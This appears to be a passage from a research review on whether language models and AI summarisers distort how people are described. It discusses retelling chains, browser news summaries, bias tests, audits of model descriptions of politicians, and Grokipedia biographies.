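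When retelling stories, ChatGPT kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, much better than non-social information, such as the student oversleeping (β = 0.321). Most of that advantage came from gossip, meaning information about other people's intense relationships, whereas people in the original experiment had retained gossip and ordinary social information equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that their gossip story was mostly negative, which may explain the difference. Because they used only one gossip story, we can't tell whether the model favoured the scandal because it was negative or because it was emotional.

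The same limit applies to the flight story. The five chains came out much alike, so the small p-value (below 0.001) mostly confirms that ChatGPT treated this one story consistently, and is weak evidence about other stories. The bad events may have mattered more to the plot, and a story that turned on good luck might have given the opposite result. A further experiment used two stories, modelled on creation myths, but its main result (β = 0.076) pools negative content with social and biologically strange content.

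Most of the change happened in the first summary, after which the text was nearly stable. This makes the finding more relevant in practice, because people usually ask for one summary, not a chain of three. The model is now almost four years old, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it plausible that later models would keep these biases, since developers were unlikely to consider most of them harmful and remove them through training.

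### A hundred retellings by a newer model

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received a message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. At the end of each chain, they told the model to share the result with a human reader.

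The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city planning to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 facts that the researchers had marked in advance. On average, 8.8 of them remained in a final text of about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Every chain kept the name of the city, and half kept the name of the city council. Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared, the hedges typically after a single step.

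The article quotes a library director who praises the project and a councilman who voted against it and expects cost overruns. Both quotations were in the category that rarely survived. When the researchers tested human readers on the final versions, only 1% could identify the councilman. If the model were generally biased towards bad news, his warning should have survived more often.

A later experiment compares positive and negative content more directly. The researchers wrote two texts on policy disputes, one about apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses and one about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text had two arguments for the proposal and two against. After 100 steps, 19% of the content of the favourable arguments remained, and 20% of the unfavourable. Persuasive strength made a much larger difference. For strong arguments, which come readily to mind and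 seem relevant to people, 25% of the content remained, compared with 14% for weak ones.

This result suggests how a summary could be unfair without any preference for bad facts. Weak arguments kept much more of their content when the model passed them on alone. An environmental argument for apartment buildings kept 34% of its content alone, but 14% when the text included three other arguments. Suppose the most striking item in the surgeon's file is her sanction, and her good record is twenty-two years of unremarkable operations. A model that keeps whatever is most striking will keep the sanction and drop the operations. In a count of retained facts this would look like negativity bias, but the same model would also keep one brilliant operation and drop a long list of small failings. The experiment on pairs of moral acts described earlier fits this explanation, since all ten models seemed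 to give extra weight to an extreme act when it was a good one.

### What happens to strong emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested tone, using five versions of a social media post in which someone leaves a job after five years, takes a new one and moves to another city. The versions ranged from a flat announcement to one with capital letters and tears of joy, and a language model rated the emotional intensity of each retelling from 1 to 7. Over 100 steps, the rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 for the most intense post and from 5.05 to 1.50 for the second most intense, but only from 4.02 to 3.17 for the moderate one.

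All five posts started out mildly positive, and most of them drifted towards neutral. The second most intense post went past neutral to slightly negative, falling from 5.89 to 3.01 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Its writer had called herself both thrilled and terrified, and the researchers suspect that the retellings lost the positive context and kept the distress. This is only one post, but it shows that muting strong language can make a text more negative as well as less.

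In a second set of posts about the same career change, the writer expressed anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. After 100 steps, the rating model still rated 94% of the angry posts as angry, 96% of the anxious ones as anxious and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. Only 32% of the hopeful posts were still rated hopeful, and most of the others were rated joyful. Only 4% of the disgusted posts were still rated disgusted, while 61% were rated hopeful and 33% anxious. The disgusted post was the one built on moral condemnation, so the model removed the language people use when they think someone has behaved vilely.

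Telling the model to address a human reader then reduced the share of angry posts that still read as angry from 94% to 59%, and the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%. Joyful posts stayed as they were. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), 100 retellings had raised the angry posts from 1.28 to 2.24, and this single instruction raised them to 3.67, close to neutral. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model treats being positive as part of being helpful to people.

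The last step is probably more informative about ordinary use than the hundred before it, because a chatbot usually writes for a human. It suggests that a chatbot would pass on an angry complaint about the surgeon in a much milder form. However, the experiment didn't test whether a model also softens a writer's condemnation of a named person, since the emotions in these posts belong to someone writing about their own career. The ratings also covered only emotion, not which facts about the old employer survived.

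### Calm wording and damaging facts

The findings that ChatGPT kept bad events and Gemini toned down bad feelings are compatible, because a summary can do both. For example, a summary of an article about the surgeon might keep the sanction but drop a former patient's insult and two of her three achievements. The tone would improve, but the sanction would be one of two facts about her instead of one of four.

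Calm wording may even make the sanction more damaging, because people tend to believe calm text. In the experiment on certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all were near 4.4. Human readers found the results more credible than the originals. For the tentative text, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a 7-point scale. Readers also thought its level of confidence was more appropriate (4.74 against 3.72), although the evidence about sweeteners had not changed.

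This process can remove the words that mark a claim as an allegation. A careful newspaper might write that a former colleague says the surgeon may have altered a second set of notes, that she denies it, and that the board has opened no inquiry. A short version that drops the source, the "may" and the denial would read "The surgeon altered a second set of notes." It contains no hostile words and stays close to the original topic, but it presents an unproven claim as fact.

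It is less clear how often this happens. Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that assertions often remain after their hedges are dropped, which they call certainty inflation. But in the library article, the items they labelled as claims, including the complaint that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared as quickly as the hedges did. If an allegation disappears along with its qualifications, the summary does not harm the surgeon. In the sweetener texts, the most assertive versions lost an average of 2.27 points of certainty, while the most tentative gained 1.70, so a reckless accusation might well come out milder. The risk is greatest when a careful writer has hedged an allegation that is striking enough to stay in the summary.

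### Summaries of real interviews, reviews and news

One advantage of experiments on real texts is that nobody wrote the material to test a theory. In the older of two such studies, by Alessa and colleagues, GPT-3.5's changes of tone nearly balanced out. The figures for all four models show that the pattern depends on whether the text is a news interview or a product review.

In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9–13.1% of all summaries). In the reviews it was from positive to neutral, at 6.2–7.4% for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. So the models were moving both positive and negative texts towards neutral, which resembles the muting that Gemini showed in the long chains. Summarising can therefore weaken praise as much as criticism. Complete reversals, from praise to criticism or the other way round, never exceeded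 2.2%.

The results for neutral sources were different. Neutral interviews became negative in 7.3–8.6% of all summaries and positive in only 2.0–2.9%, while neutral reviews became positive more often than negative. This may be because a short summary emphasises the main subject, which is often a problem in a news interview and often a product the buyer likes in a review. If so, a summary would be likely to turn a neutral account of the surgeon's sanction negative, but not a neutral account of her career.

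The summaries also resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle or the end. By a stricter criterion, between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle. The effect is modest, but two files containing the same facts about the surgeon could be summarised differently if one opened with the sanction and the other mentioned it halfway through.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summaries that ordinary readers see. In February and March 2026, they summarised each of 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets with the built-in functions of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, then compared the 41,331 summaries with the articles.

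The browsers gave neutral summaries to 34.8% of the negative articles and negative summaries to 8.8% of the neutral ones. Overall, 49% of the articles were negative, compared with 35–38% of the summaries, depending on the browser. The browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of those that did not. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2% of fearful articles, and introduced it more often, in 11.7% of the others.

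The negativity classifier agreed with human labels only 85% of the time. But negative and neutral articles were about equally common, so random errors cannot explain a gap as wide as 34.8% versus 8.8%. This is the best evidence so far that current products soften the tone of what people read about politics.

The researchers also rated how each text treated the two main American parties, including their politicians, which brings the study closer to real people. The browsers neutralised 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading 20 of the articles, Xia and colleagues concluded that favourable articles often rely on framing and a one-sided choice of quotations, which a summary easily removes. Hostile articles more often contain specific criticism, which a summary keeps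 because it is the article's content.

The totals give little support to a general rule that summaries lose praise and keep criticism. Among the source articles, those hostile to Republicans outnumbered the favourable ones by 5.0 to 1. The ratio rose to 7.2 in Edge's summaries, but it was 5.0 in Comet's and 5.2 in Chrome's. For Democrats, it fell from 2.8 in the articles to between 2.3 and 2.6 in the summaries. Articles that favoured Republicans were also rare (835 of 13,777), and a rare label contains a larger share of mistakes. The classifier may therefore have mislabelled some neutral articles as favourable and then correctly labelled their summaries as neutral, which would make it look as if the summaries had removed praise. Edge does seem to treat articles that favour Republicans differently, but that is a question of political slant rather than negativity bias.

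### When a summary comes out harsher than its source

The averages don't show the cases that matter most to people who are described negatively. Xia and colleagues examined 159 neutral articles whose summaries were negative in all three browsers. The negativity came from moving scepticism and criticism forward, condensing them and dropping most of the mitigating context, not from invented content.

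A parallel analysis covered articles that became more fearful when summarised. One was an MSNBC article about a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", funded by cuts to government spending. The article contained 20 paragraphs of background, detailed sums and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with short, explicit claims, including that the cheques were almost certainly not going to happen. That may be a fair statement of the article's conclusion, but it leaves out the reasons that might have softened it.

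In the surgeon's case, a summary may lose details that explain the sanction without cancelling it. For example, she might have reported the altered notes herself, or the board might have found that no patient came to harm. These minor facts make sense only alongside the major one, so a summariser that has to save words will tend to cut them first. It would also tend to cut qualifications on an achievement, such as the fact that she shared a prize with six colleagues. Whether the overall effect is negative depends on whether bad facts usually come with more context than good ones. In careful reporting they probably do, because an accusation, unlike a prize, calls for a reply.

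The browsers also made mistakes about who had said or done what. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, the articles contradicted 19 and failed to support another 144. Wrong attribution accounted for 51 of these 163 sentences. A typical error merges "A said X" and "B said Y" into a claim that both people said both things. In a report of a dispute, this can attribute an accusation to someone who never made it.

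Small changes of wording can also make a person look worse. One article said that Donald Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his former rival Nikki Haley or her supporters, but a summary said he had made none. Another summary contained an error more favourable to Trump. It attributed his refusal to name a starting date for immigration raids to security concerns, which the article had not mentioned. Xia and colleagues sorted the errors by type and severity, not by whether they helped or harmed the person described, so these two examples don't show whether the errors lean negative or positive overall.

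### Asking for a verdict

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including negativity bias. They gave each model an object with three good and three bad aspects and asked directly which group had the greater weight. Then they replaced every aspect with its opposite and asked again.

The reversal helps separate negativity bias from a preference for certain features. Suppose a laptop is fast, light and sturdy, but has a poor battery, a dim screen and a noisy fan. A model that gives more weight to the second group may simply rate batteries and screens as more important. After the reversal, the laptop is slow, heavy and flimsy, with a good battery, a bright screen and a quiet fan. A model that rates batteries and screens as more important will choose the second group again, although it is now the good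 one, while a model with a negativity bias will switch to the first group, which is now the bad one.

The models answered on a 7-point scale, and the researchers gave each pair of answers a score between −1 and 1. For most of their tests, they calculated the score by dividing the difference between the two answers by the larger one. If a model answers 6 (towards the second group) and then 2 (towards the first), it scores (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67. If it answers 6 both times, it scores 0. The researchers ran 1,000 tests for each bias, set in 200 different business situations.

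GPT-4o showed almost no negativity bias, scoring 0.04, but it scored 0.62 for loss aversion. Loss aversion was measured by the model's preference for a sure gain over a gamble with a higher expected value but a possible loss. A model's answers can thus show caution about losses without giving bad aspects more weight. Negativity bias comes sixteenth of the 30 biases in the results chart, which appears to run from the strongest average bias to the weakest.

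The low score is weak evidence against negativity bias. It relies on the model's own report of how much weight the aspects have, and a model might rate them as equal but still base its recommendation on the bad ones. Strong preferences in opposite directions can also average out to near zero, and GPT-4o filled in the test templates that it then answered.

Most importantly, an object such as a laptop has no character. A buyer who hears a noisy fan learns only about the fan, but people who learn that a surgeon altered patient notes doubt everything else the surgeon has written. The argument that bad acts are especially informative is about honesty and intention, which laptops lack, so a model could pass this test and still judge people too harshly. A high score would not have shown that a model was unfair to people either, because an unreliable battery might be a good reason not to buy a laptop.

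Some other tests in the collection are more relevant to people than the negativity test is. In the halo test, a model rates one attribute of an asset after being told something good or bad about an unrelated attribute. The average score was 0.34, so the unrelated information did affect the ratings. But the score combines the effects of good and bad information, so it doesn't show which is stronger. Another test describes a controversial action and offers two kinds of explanation, one based on character and one on circumstances. A model scores high if it chooses circumstances when cast as the person who acted, and character when cast as an observer. GPT-4o scored 0.18, a mild tendency in that direction.

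Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked language models to judge a person. They built on a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people estimated whether a man or a woman was more likely to be a doctor. Most participants sensibly used what they knew about the number of men and women in the profession. Yet they judged someone else who reasoned the same way to be unintelligent and immoral, and many called that person sexist.

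GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that a man and a woman work in a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their estimates were close to what probability theory requires. But when the models judged the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned as they had, they condemned that person more than humans had. The researchers ran five experiments, with more than 5,000 trials in total.

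This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model judging a person more harshly than people do. It doesn't test negativity bias, because the models did not also judge someone for an equally revealing good act. They may have been reacting to this particular offence. Saying aloud that the man is probably the doctor goes beyond calculating a probability, and a listener might reasonably take the remark as weak evidence of prejudice.

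The models' own estimates also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. In at least 99% of the trials, they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0%. On that assumption, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, regardless of sex. If the person being judged still took sex into account after hearing about the surgery, the models had grounds to think less of that person's reasoning, but not to give a low rating for morality.

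*Behavioral Inference at Scale* found that evil characters are easier to recognise than good ones, but this does not show that language models judge people harshly, because no language model did the judging. The language model Llama 3.1-8B played characters based on the moral types in the game Dungeons & Dragons as they moved around a grid and met guards, merchants and officials. A separate program, trained only for this task, then tried to work out each character's type from its behaviour.

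The advantage for evil characters was also uneven. The program recognised 59.4% of the "chaotic evil" characters and 41.6% of the "lawful evil" ones. If the overall figure of 43.0% gives the three evil types equal weight, the rate for the third was only about 28%, which is below the average for good characters. The actor was not always convincing either. When a prison warden offered one chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to the authorities. The program did worse when other language models played the parts. At most, the experiment supports the idea that some bad behaviour is especially diagnostic.

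### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Four older models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and three commercial browsers all moved emotional texts towards neutral, and the texts included both invented posts and real journalism. The information they lost was also somewhat similar. The long chains lost hedges and sources, while the browsers sometimes lost mitigating context and confused who had said what. Both kinds of loss can hurt a person even as the wording becomes milder.

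Studies disagree on whether models favour negative content when choosing what to keep. ChatGPT kept more bad events than good ones in the flight story, Gemini kept arguments for and against a policy equally well, and the browsers showed no consistent preference for criticism of politicians over praise. About three years of development separate the models, but the tasks and instructions also differed. A story about a journey needs things to go wrong, whereas a policy text with two arguments on each side is easy to summarise evenly. ChatGPT had to shorten a story, while Gemini had to pass on what was important. The flight story result comes from only fifteen summaries, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield have published their data and code, so a small project could repeat the experiment with a current model and a few more stories to help find out which difference matters.

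GPT-4o showed almost no negativity bias about objects but condemned a person more severely than humans did. These results are compatible because the two tests have different baselines. The first compares the weight given to bad aspects with the weight given to good ones, and the second compares the model with people. A model could weigh a laptop's good and bad aspects equally and still judge sexism more severely than people do.

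Almost all the people in these experiments are invented, including the man with the bag, the councilman, the unhappy employee and the person who guessed that the doctor was a man. The main exception is the politicians in the browser study, where the ratings covered whole parties together with their members. The prompt contains all the information a model has about an invented person. A description of a real person may also reflect years of press coverage, which could make it harsher than the source text, or any caution about living people that developers have trained into the model, which could make it kinder. Experiments with invented people cannot measure either effect.

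## Audits of how models describe named public figures

Experimenters cannot control the reputations of public figures. Auditors have mostly studied politicians. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 3,991 politically important people in up to six languages. They collected the answers in November and December 2024, so the models are now several generations behind.

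The names came from Pantheon, a database of well-known people built from Wikipedia. Everyone on the list was born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Most were politicians or soldiers, but 1,087 of them, including the footballer Romelu Lukaku, had occupations that the researchers considered the least controversial.

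The researchers first prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by a name. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own answer, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person described, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Models often refused when asked directly for a moral evaluation, and attributing the text to someone else made refusals rarer.

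In an earlier version of their paper, Buyl and colleagues (2024) print Claude's full answer about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The answer covers the surveillance programmes he exposed, the espionage charges, his Russian citizenship and the changes in surveillance law that followed. It mentions that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor. Claude rated this text neutral, which seems right for its tone, but the rating does not show whether Claude chose the facts fairly.

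### Mostly positive ratings

Most of the ratings were positive or very positive, and relatively few were negative or very negative. Buyl and colleagues converted them to numbers, from 0 for very negative to 1 for very positive, and a typical model's average was above the neutral value of 0.5. The clearest exception was Teuken, a small German model that tended to rate its own descriptions as very negative. Answers were most positive in Arabic and Chinese and least positive in Russian.

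These models, then, did not generally describe public figures with hostility. This is useful evidence about tone, but much weaker evidence about how much weight the models give to bad facts. Most people famous enough for this list probably have more achievements than scandals, so a model that counted bad facts three times over would still pass this audit easily. In the earlier arithmetic, a surgeon with twenty good facts still averaged about +1.5 when her sanction was counted that way.

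The average rating may also be too high. The researchers dropped 14.26% of the answers because the model refused or because the text did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. For example, a content filter blocked Gemini's answer about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. If filters mostly block answers about notorious people, the data is missing some of the lowest ratings.

The paper's main comparisons can't be used to test for negativity bias, because they remove the overall level of favour. GPT-4 had given each person ideological labels, such as support for human rights or criticism of the European Union, and the researchers averaged the ratings of everyone with a given label. They then subtracted the overall averages for that label and for the language or region. Suppose one group of models rates human-rights advocates 0.7 and nationalists 0.5, and another group rates them 0.4 and 0.2.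 After both subtractions, all four numbers are zero, so the two groups of models look identical even though the second rates both kinds of people below neutral.

The researchers had good reason to subtract. They could not tell whether "very positive" means the same in Chinese as in English, since cross-cultural surveys have found that East Asian respondents tend to give more socially desirable answers. They also doubt that a neutral standard exists. One of them, Tijl De Bie, said in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That may be true of an overall verdict on Snowden. But it is less convincing for the narrower question of whether a model gives a bad fact more weight than an equally informative good one, because answering that does not require a neutral view of anybody's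 politics.

### Who gets the warmer description

The comparisons show that descriptions of the same person can differ considerably by model and language. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among American models, Google's Gemini gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok gave more favourable descriptions of those associated with national sovereignty.

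*State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports two audits of commercial models in which questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. A user who asks whether a Chinese official is corrupt may therefore get a more favorable answer in Chinese.

In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the label most relevant to negativity bias marks people whose Wikipedia summaries connect them with political corruption. Models from Arabic-speaking countries rated these people relatively favourably, and models from Russian companies rated them relatively harshly. This suggests that a corruption scandal lowers some models' ratings more than others'. But "relatively favourably" could still mean below neutral, and the people with this label share other traits that may explain the difference. Nobody checked the labels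 systematically either.

Comparisons between left and right have the same limitation. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) examined what models wrote about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o-mini scored each text as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive). Conversational models wrote more positively about people left of centre than right of centre, and their tone towards the right also seemed to vary more.

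The gap between left-wing and right-wing figures does not show whether a model describes people negatively in general. If left-wing figures average +0.6 and right-wing figures +0.3, the model describes both groups positively on average. If it described everyone half a point more negatively, the averages would be +0.1 and −0.2, but the gap would be the same. The gap also does not prove unfair treatment of the right, because Rozado did not match the 290 people for what they had done.

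Rozado also tested base models, which showed a much milder gap in the same direction. He warns that base models often write incoherently, which makes the scores noisy and can hide a real gap. For example, if half of a base model's texts contain no clear view of the person and score 0, a gap of 0.4 in the other half shrinks to 0.2 overall. The milder gap in base models therefore may not mean that tuning creates most of the bias.

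### When only the name changes

Auditors can keep a politician's conduct from affecting the measurement by swapping names in otherwise identical text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) applies this method to 984 politicians, using 16 open-weight models and three languages (English, Russian and Chinese). Including similar tests on countries and companies, the audit produced about 1.9 billion data points.

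GPT-5.1 wrote roughly 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks, in which the models judged sentiment, leadership, policy intent or misconduct. Each sentence contains enough information to settle the right answer. For instance, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" describes a conflict of interest, whoever X is. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and the researchers combine these into one score, which is higher when the model leans towards favourable answers. They then compare each name with all the others in the same sentence:

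bias score = (score with this name − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names

Each politician's final score is an average over all sentences and tasks. Politicians of the left and centre averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right −0.052. Differences between individuals were much larger. Jacinda Ardern had the highest score (+0.55), followed by Alexei Navalny (+0.50) and Joe Biden (+0.37). Donald Trump had the lowest (−0.87), followed by Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) and Marine Le Pen (−0.52). Far-right politicians did worst on the policy intent task, where models associated them with populism and lobbying, but slightly better than the others on the leadership task.

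Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. Women make up about a fifth of the list, so the averages cancel out almost exactly when weighted by group size. They must, because every score is measured relative to the average politician. The scores therefore can't show a negative bias that applies to all politicians. Running the sentences again with a placeholder such as "the politician", or with the names of unknown people, would reveal it. This would be fairly easy to add, since Elbouanani and colleagues have published their code and sentences.

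A large score can also reflect a small effect, because the unit is the standard deviation across names, which may be tiny. If the scores for a sentence had a standard deviation of only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, Trump's −0.87 would mean a drop of less than 0.02, which would rarely change a model's answer.

Elbouanani and colleagues found that names had a stronger effect in base models than in versions trained to follow instructions, which seems to conflict with Rozado's result. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper gives the same two averages (0.432 and 0.346) for this comparison and for a separate one about languages. The studies also measured different things, since Rozado looked only at the gap between left and right, while Elbouanani and colleagues counted any effect of a name. Still, their base models only had to choose between labels, so incoherent writing mattered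 less. Their result therefore makes it more plausible that noise hid some of the bias in Rozado's base models.

The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini. It also tested only classification, which may not predict how fairly a model writes about a person. For example, a model that misjudges a sentence because it mentions Trump might still write a fair paragraph about him.

### Encyclopedia articles written by a model

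Since October 2025, xAI's Grokipedia has offered many model-written biographies that anyone can read. The ratings by Vlahos and colleagues suggested that its articles on politicians were more often too kind than too harsh. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with their Wikipedia counterparts in February 2026 and again five days after the November midterm elections. The second comparison covered 1,614 people. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two.

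In February, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while the Democrats' biographies hardly moved on average. This looks like favouritism towards one party, but the politicians' own positions explain it better. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the November data fit a straight line:

shift in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism

Conservatism here is a score calculated from votes in Congress, from about −1 for the most liberal members to about +1 for the most conservative. A biography shifts left by about 0.07 for a politician who scores −0.6, does not shift for one at −0.3, and shifts right by about 0.18 for one at +0.5. Biographies of Republicans whose races had received money from Elon Musk's political action committee showed no reliable extra shift.

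Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, Grokipedia tends to flatter politicians on both sides, which is the opposite of negativity bias. But their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position. For example, when Grokipedia reports that the Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, it introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 1 for this sentence, compared with almost 0 for Wikipedia's version. His supporters use the term "pro-life", but an opponent of the ban could read the phrase as a criticism.

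Some Grokipedia articles are clearly harsher than Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares the two sites' entries on Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, and the US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal. Both Grokipedia entries gave more prominence to alleged controversies. For example, the introduction to Jayapal's mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state" in 2023. An average over all sentences barely reflects this difference in prominence, because it gives a sentence in the introduction the same weight as one near the end, which far fewer people read. However, Triedman and Mantzarlis chose these entries because they differed so much from Wikipedia's, so they don't show what a typical article is like.

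Broader evidence on praise and conflict is mixed. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They found broadly similar framing in the opening sections, but describe Grokipedia's language as more conflict-oriented and moralised. However, Vlahos and colleagues cite an analysis of article introductions on US politics that found more praise and less emphasis on conflict in Grokipedia.

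Hadad and colleagues also examined which articles Grok rewrites and which it copies from Wikipedia. Other things being equal, Grok was more likely to copy popular pages and to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes between editors. An audit restricted to famous people would therefore miss many of the biographies Grok rewrites.

Comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia cannot show which is fairer. Vlahos and colleagues cite evidence that Wikipedia associates right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Part of Grokipedia's shift could be a correction if Wikipedia describes Republicans too negatively, but the shift is a distortion if the sentiment reflects their records.

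### Candidates and live search

An assistant that searches the web can describe someone using articles published that morning. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) includes a case study of AI agents that uses five questions about the 2026 midterm elections and a pool of 40 search results. One question is whether any recent stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate, might affect the outcome of his election. One of the articles for this question falsely attributed views about 9/11 to him. An assistant that summarised this article faithfully would give a false and damaging account of him, even if it had no negativity bias.

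The wording of the question also matters. Someone who asks for stories that could change an election is arguably asking for scandals, since a scandal is more likely to do that than ordinary campaigning, so a mostly negative answer might be a good one. To find out whether an assistant tends to be negative without such a prompt, an auditor would have to ask a more open question about the same candidate, using the same articles.

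When an assistant uses search, auditors can save the results and check whether its answer kept more of the criticism in them than of the praise. They can't do this when a model answers from memory. They would need to repeat the test often, because both model updates and political events can change the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracks answers about candidates and other election topics over time for this reason.

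### A harsh model, a harsh record or bad conduct

A model's unfavourable description of a politician may reflect bias introduced by the model, hostile press coverage, or conduct that any fair writer would mention prominently. None of these audits has an independent measure of how people behaved, so a low rating alone is compatible with all three explanations.

The name-swapping audit shows how difficult such a measure would be. Berlusconi had a final conviction for tax fraud, and the low score for his name might reflect his conduct. Navalny's name had the second-highest score, although he had convictions for fraud and embezzlement. The European Court of Human Rights found those convictions arbitrary, so a fair description should not hold them against him as it would an ordinary fraud conviction. A proper baseline has to consider whether convictions were fair, because an auditor who simply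 counted them would conclude that the models described Navalny far too favorably.

Elbouanani and colleagues avoid this problem by using sentences whose wording determines the answer, so even a deserved reputation should make no difference. Their result is therefore good evidence that models rely on reputation where they shouldn't. But the audit doesn't test how models answer a question like "Who was Berlusconi?", where his record is the subject and the model has to decide how much of the answer to devote to the fraud.

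Comparing several models' descriptions of the same person also holds conduct constant. Suppose one model's description of Snowden rates 0.25 and another's rates 0.75. Whatever the fair rating is, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more. This holds only if all models use the scale in the same way, which Buyl and colleagues were unwilling to assume. The comparison also does not show which model is wrong, and it cannot detect an error that all the models share. If models learn negativity bias from human writing, they probably learn it from much the same writing, so we should expect a shared error.

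## How training data and preference tuning change the portrait

Human writing can look kind or harsh depending on the measure. In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed the "Pollyanna hypothesis" that people everywhere tend to use positive words. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, 2014) tested this on 24 collections of text in 10 languages, using the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words from each. People rated about 100,000 words for emotional content. The words leaned positive across the languages, and rarer words were about as positive as common ones.

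A base model learns to predict text, so it should pick up this positive lean. But ratings of single words tell us little about how people describe each other. "The award-winning surgeon altered a patient's notes" describes misconduct, yet it contains one plainly positive word and no plainly negative one. *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* quotes the original paper's concluding caution that the finding "in no way asserts all natural texts will skew positive".

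Political news often leans negative. *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election* (Patterson, 2016) found that 77% of Donald Trump's general election coverage was negative. Over the whole campaign, coverage was 62% negative for Hillary Clinton and 56% negative for Trump. The analysis covered ten national outlets, according to The Columbian. Coverage of the 2000 race had been 75% negative, so the 2016 candidates can't fully explain the negative coverage.

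News about people in general looks much more positive. For *Author's Sentiment Prediction* (2020), Bastan, Koupaee and colleagues collected 5,339 articles, each mainly about one person. Paid annotators judged the writer's attitude to that person as positive in 51% of the articles, neutral in 37% and negative in 11%. The articles came from collections that researchers had built for other purposes, so these shares may not hold for news as a whole.

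Part of the gap comes from different definitions of "negative." In Patterson's data, a story about the FBI reopening its investigation into Clinton's emails was negative for her, however evenly the reporter wrote it. Annotators who judged only the author's attitude could have called the same story neutral. A model that learned from such stories might therefore learn to present a damaging choice of facts in a calm tone. Patterson's positive and negative shares also add up to 100%, so they don't include neutral stories. But only 19% of the articles in Bastan and colleagues' collection are negative, even after excluding the neutral ones.

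Fame seems to explain some of the rest. Four people were the main subject of 827 articles in that collection, and 17% of those articles were negative, compared with 11% of the others. *Beyond Neutrality* (Andrich, 2025) analysed almost 900,000 articles about 1,095 American politicians and also found that the most visible ones, especially women, received more negative coverage. Coverage of presidential candidates is therefore probably a poor guide to what a model has read about less famous people, such as a surgeon.

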